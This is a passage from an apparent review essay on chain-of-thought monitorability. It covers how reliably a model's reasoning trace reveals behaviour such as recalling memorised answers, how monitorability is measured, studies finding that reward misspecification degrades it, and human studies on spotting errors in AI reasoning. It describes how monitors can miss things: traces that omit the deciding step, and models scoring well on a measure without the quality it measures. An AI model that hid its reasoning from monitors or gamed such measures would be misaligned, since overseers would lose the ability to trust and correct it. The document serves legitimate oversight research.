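*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets three requirements for monitoring: the information must be in the trace, a reader must be able to understand it, and the monitor must draw the right conclusion from it. The shifted Catalan list meets the first requirement but doesn't meet the second until the reader learns the code. None of the three requires the trace to be a true account of the model's reasoning.

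An example with invented numbers shows how useful imperfect evidence can be. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a model solved a test question or remembered it from its training data, and that it remembers in 5% of runs. Its trace mentions having seen the question in 60% of those runs and in 3% of the others. When the trace contains such a remark, the chance that the model remembered the answer is

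(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.51

A remark in the trace about remembering the answer raises the chance that the model did remember it from 5% to 51%, which is enough to justify a closer look. Without such a remark, the chance falls only to about 2%. In 1,000 runs, 20 cases of remembering would go unmentioned. A monitor that looks for these remarks is useful for finding cases to investigate, but it can't be used to certify that a model solved the questions rather than remembering the answers.

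The critics' advice to verify the answer is sound for a user who only wants the right answer. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how the model reached it, because the answer can be the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

The critics' demand that traces correspond to internal computation is therefore the right standard for testimony but stricter than monitoring requires. Their argument still weakens the case for monitoring, because the 60% and 3% in the example are only measurements. If no known mechanism links the words to the behaviour, the rates could change without warning with a new model, a harder task or a different kind of training, even after years of being useful.

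### Measuring what a reader can predict

Researchers can test whether a trace affects the answer by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Korbak and colleagues object that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. The difficulty of the questions matters because traces tend to affect answers less on easy questions than on hard ones, so an average over both would overstate the effect on easy questions and understate it on hard ones.

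Newer tests directly measure monitorability, or how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes two designs. In one, researchers change something in the model's input, record whether its behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change from the text. In the other, they use questions whose answers have a known property and check whether a monitor can find evidence that the model used that property. DiffusionGemma and the corresponding Gemma model were about equally monitorable, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces, which other research had generally found less monitorable.

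These tests come much closer to what a monitor needs than the maze experiments do. But they measure how useful a trace is as evidence, so a high score doesn't show that the trace is a true account. A monitor could score well by detecting a telltale phrase that had no part in the model's decision.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the trace for legibility, which is whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Neither score measures faithfulness. The paper reports that current models are typically monitorable on tasks where they need the trace, but says this is not guaranteed to last.

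Two papers from October 2026 examine how stable monitorability is. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* finds that training with a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants can make traces less monitorable. The paper calls monitorability a matter of "good fortune rather than inevitability", which is close to the critics' view that readable meaning may be a lucky accident. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, however, reports that training a model specifically to be monitorable improved monitorability across settings, even in models where it had already degraded. The improvement was linked to greater faithfulness.

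If the second result holds up, developers can train models to produce traces with readable meaning. But training on a measure can also teach a model to score well without having the quality being measured, which is why *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* advises against training on its own scores. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open how well the gains survive further training. It also notes that recent models can do more without a trace, which weakens the argument from necessity.

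### When nobody can check the answer

Many people ask AI questions whose answers they can't look up. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied one such kind, moral judgements. Each of 800 people saw an image, a description of a situation, and a model's verdict with its reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in the reasoning in most cases, and they asked people whether it contained one.

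| Planted error | Readers who reported an error (%) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.23 |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3 | 2.22 |

Readers trusted the reasoning less as its errors became more obvious. They were worst at noticing omissions, which were also the most common type of error that Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from vision models. A confident tone reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% but left their trust almost unchanged.

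These were prompted explanations, not raw traces, but omissions matter at least as much for traces. If a trace leaves out whatever decided the answer, every step in it may still be correct, so reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem.

Showing people evidence they can check may work better than showing them an argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people verified facts with an AI's help, on items where the AI was unsure. Some saw only the evidence the AI had gathered and its search results. When the AI's judgement was right, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without this help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without the help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Other forms of help raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing evidence works only if there is evidence to gather, which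 many moral and personal questions don't have.

A reader who has only the trace can still use it to look for reasons to doubt the answer. Palod and colleagues' results give this some support. When people found R1's trace unhelpful and rejected its answer, they were right about 68% of the time. When they found the trace helpful and accepted the answer, they were right about 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% they would have got by accepting every answer. The difference could be chance in a study this small, but it fits what Park and colleagues found about omissions. A trace may look sound only because it leaves out the step that went wrong, so a visible contradiction is a stronger reason to distrust an answer than a sound-looking trace is to trust it.
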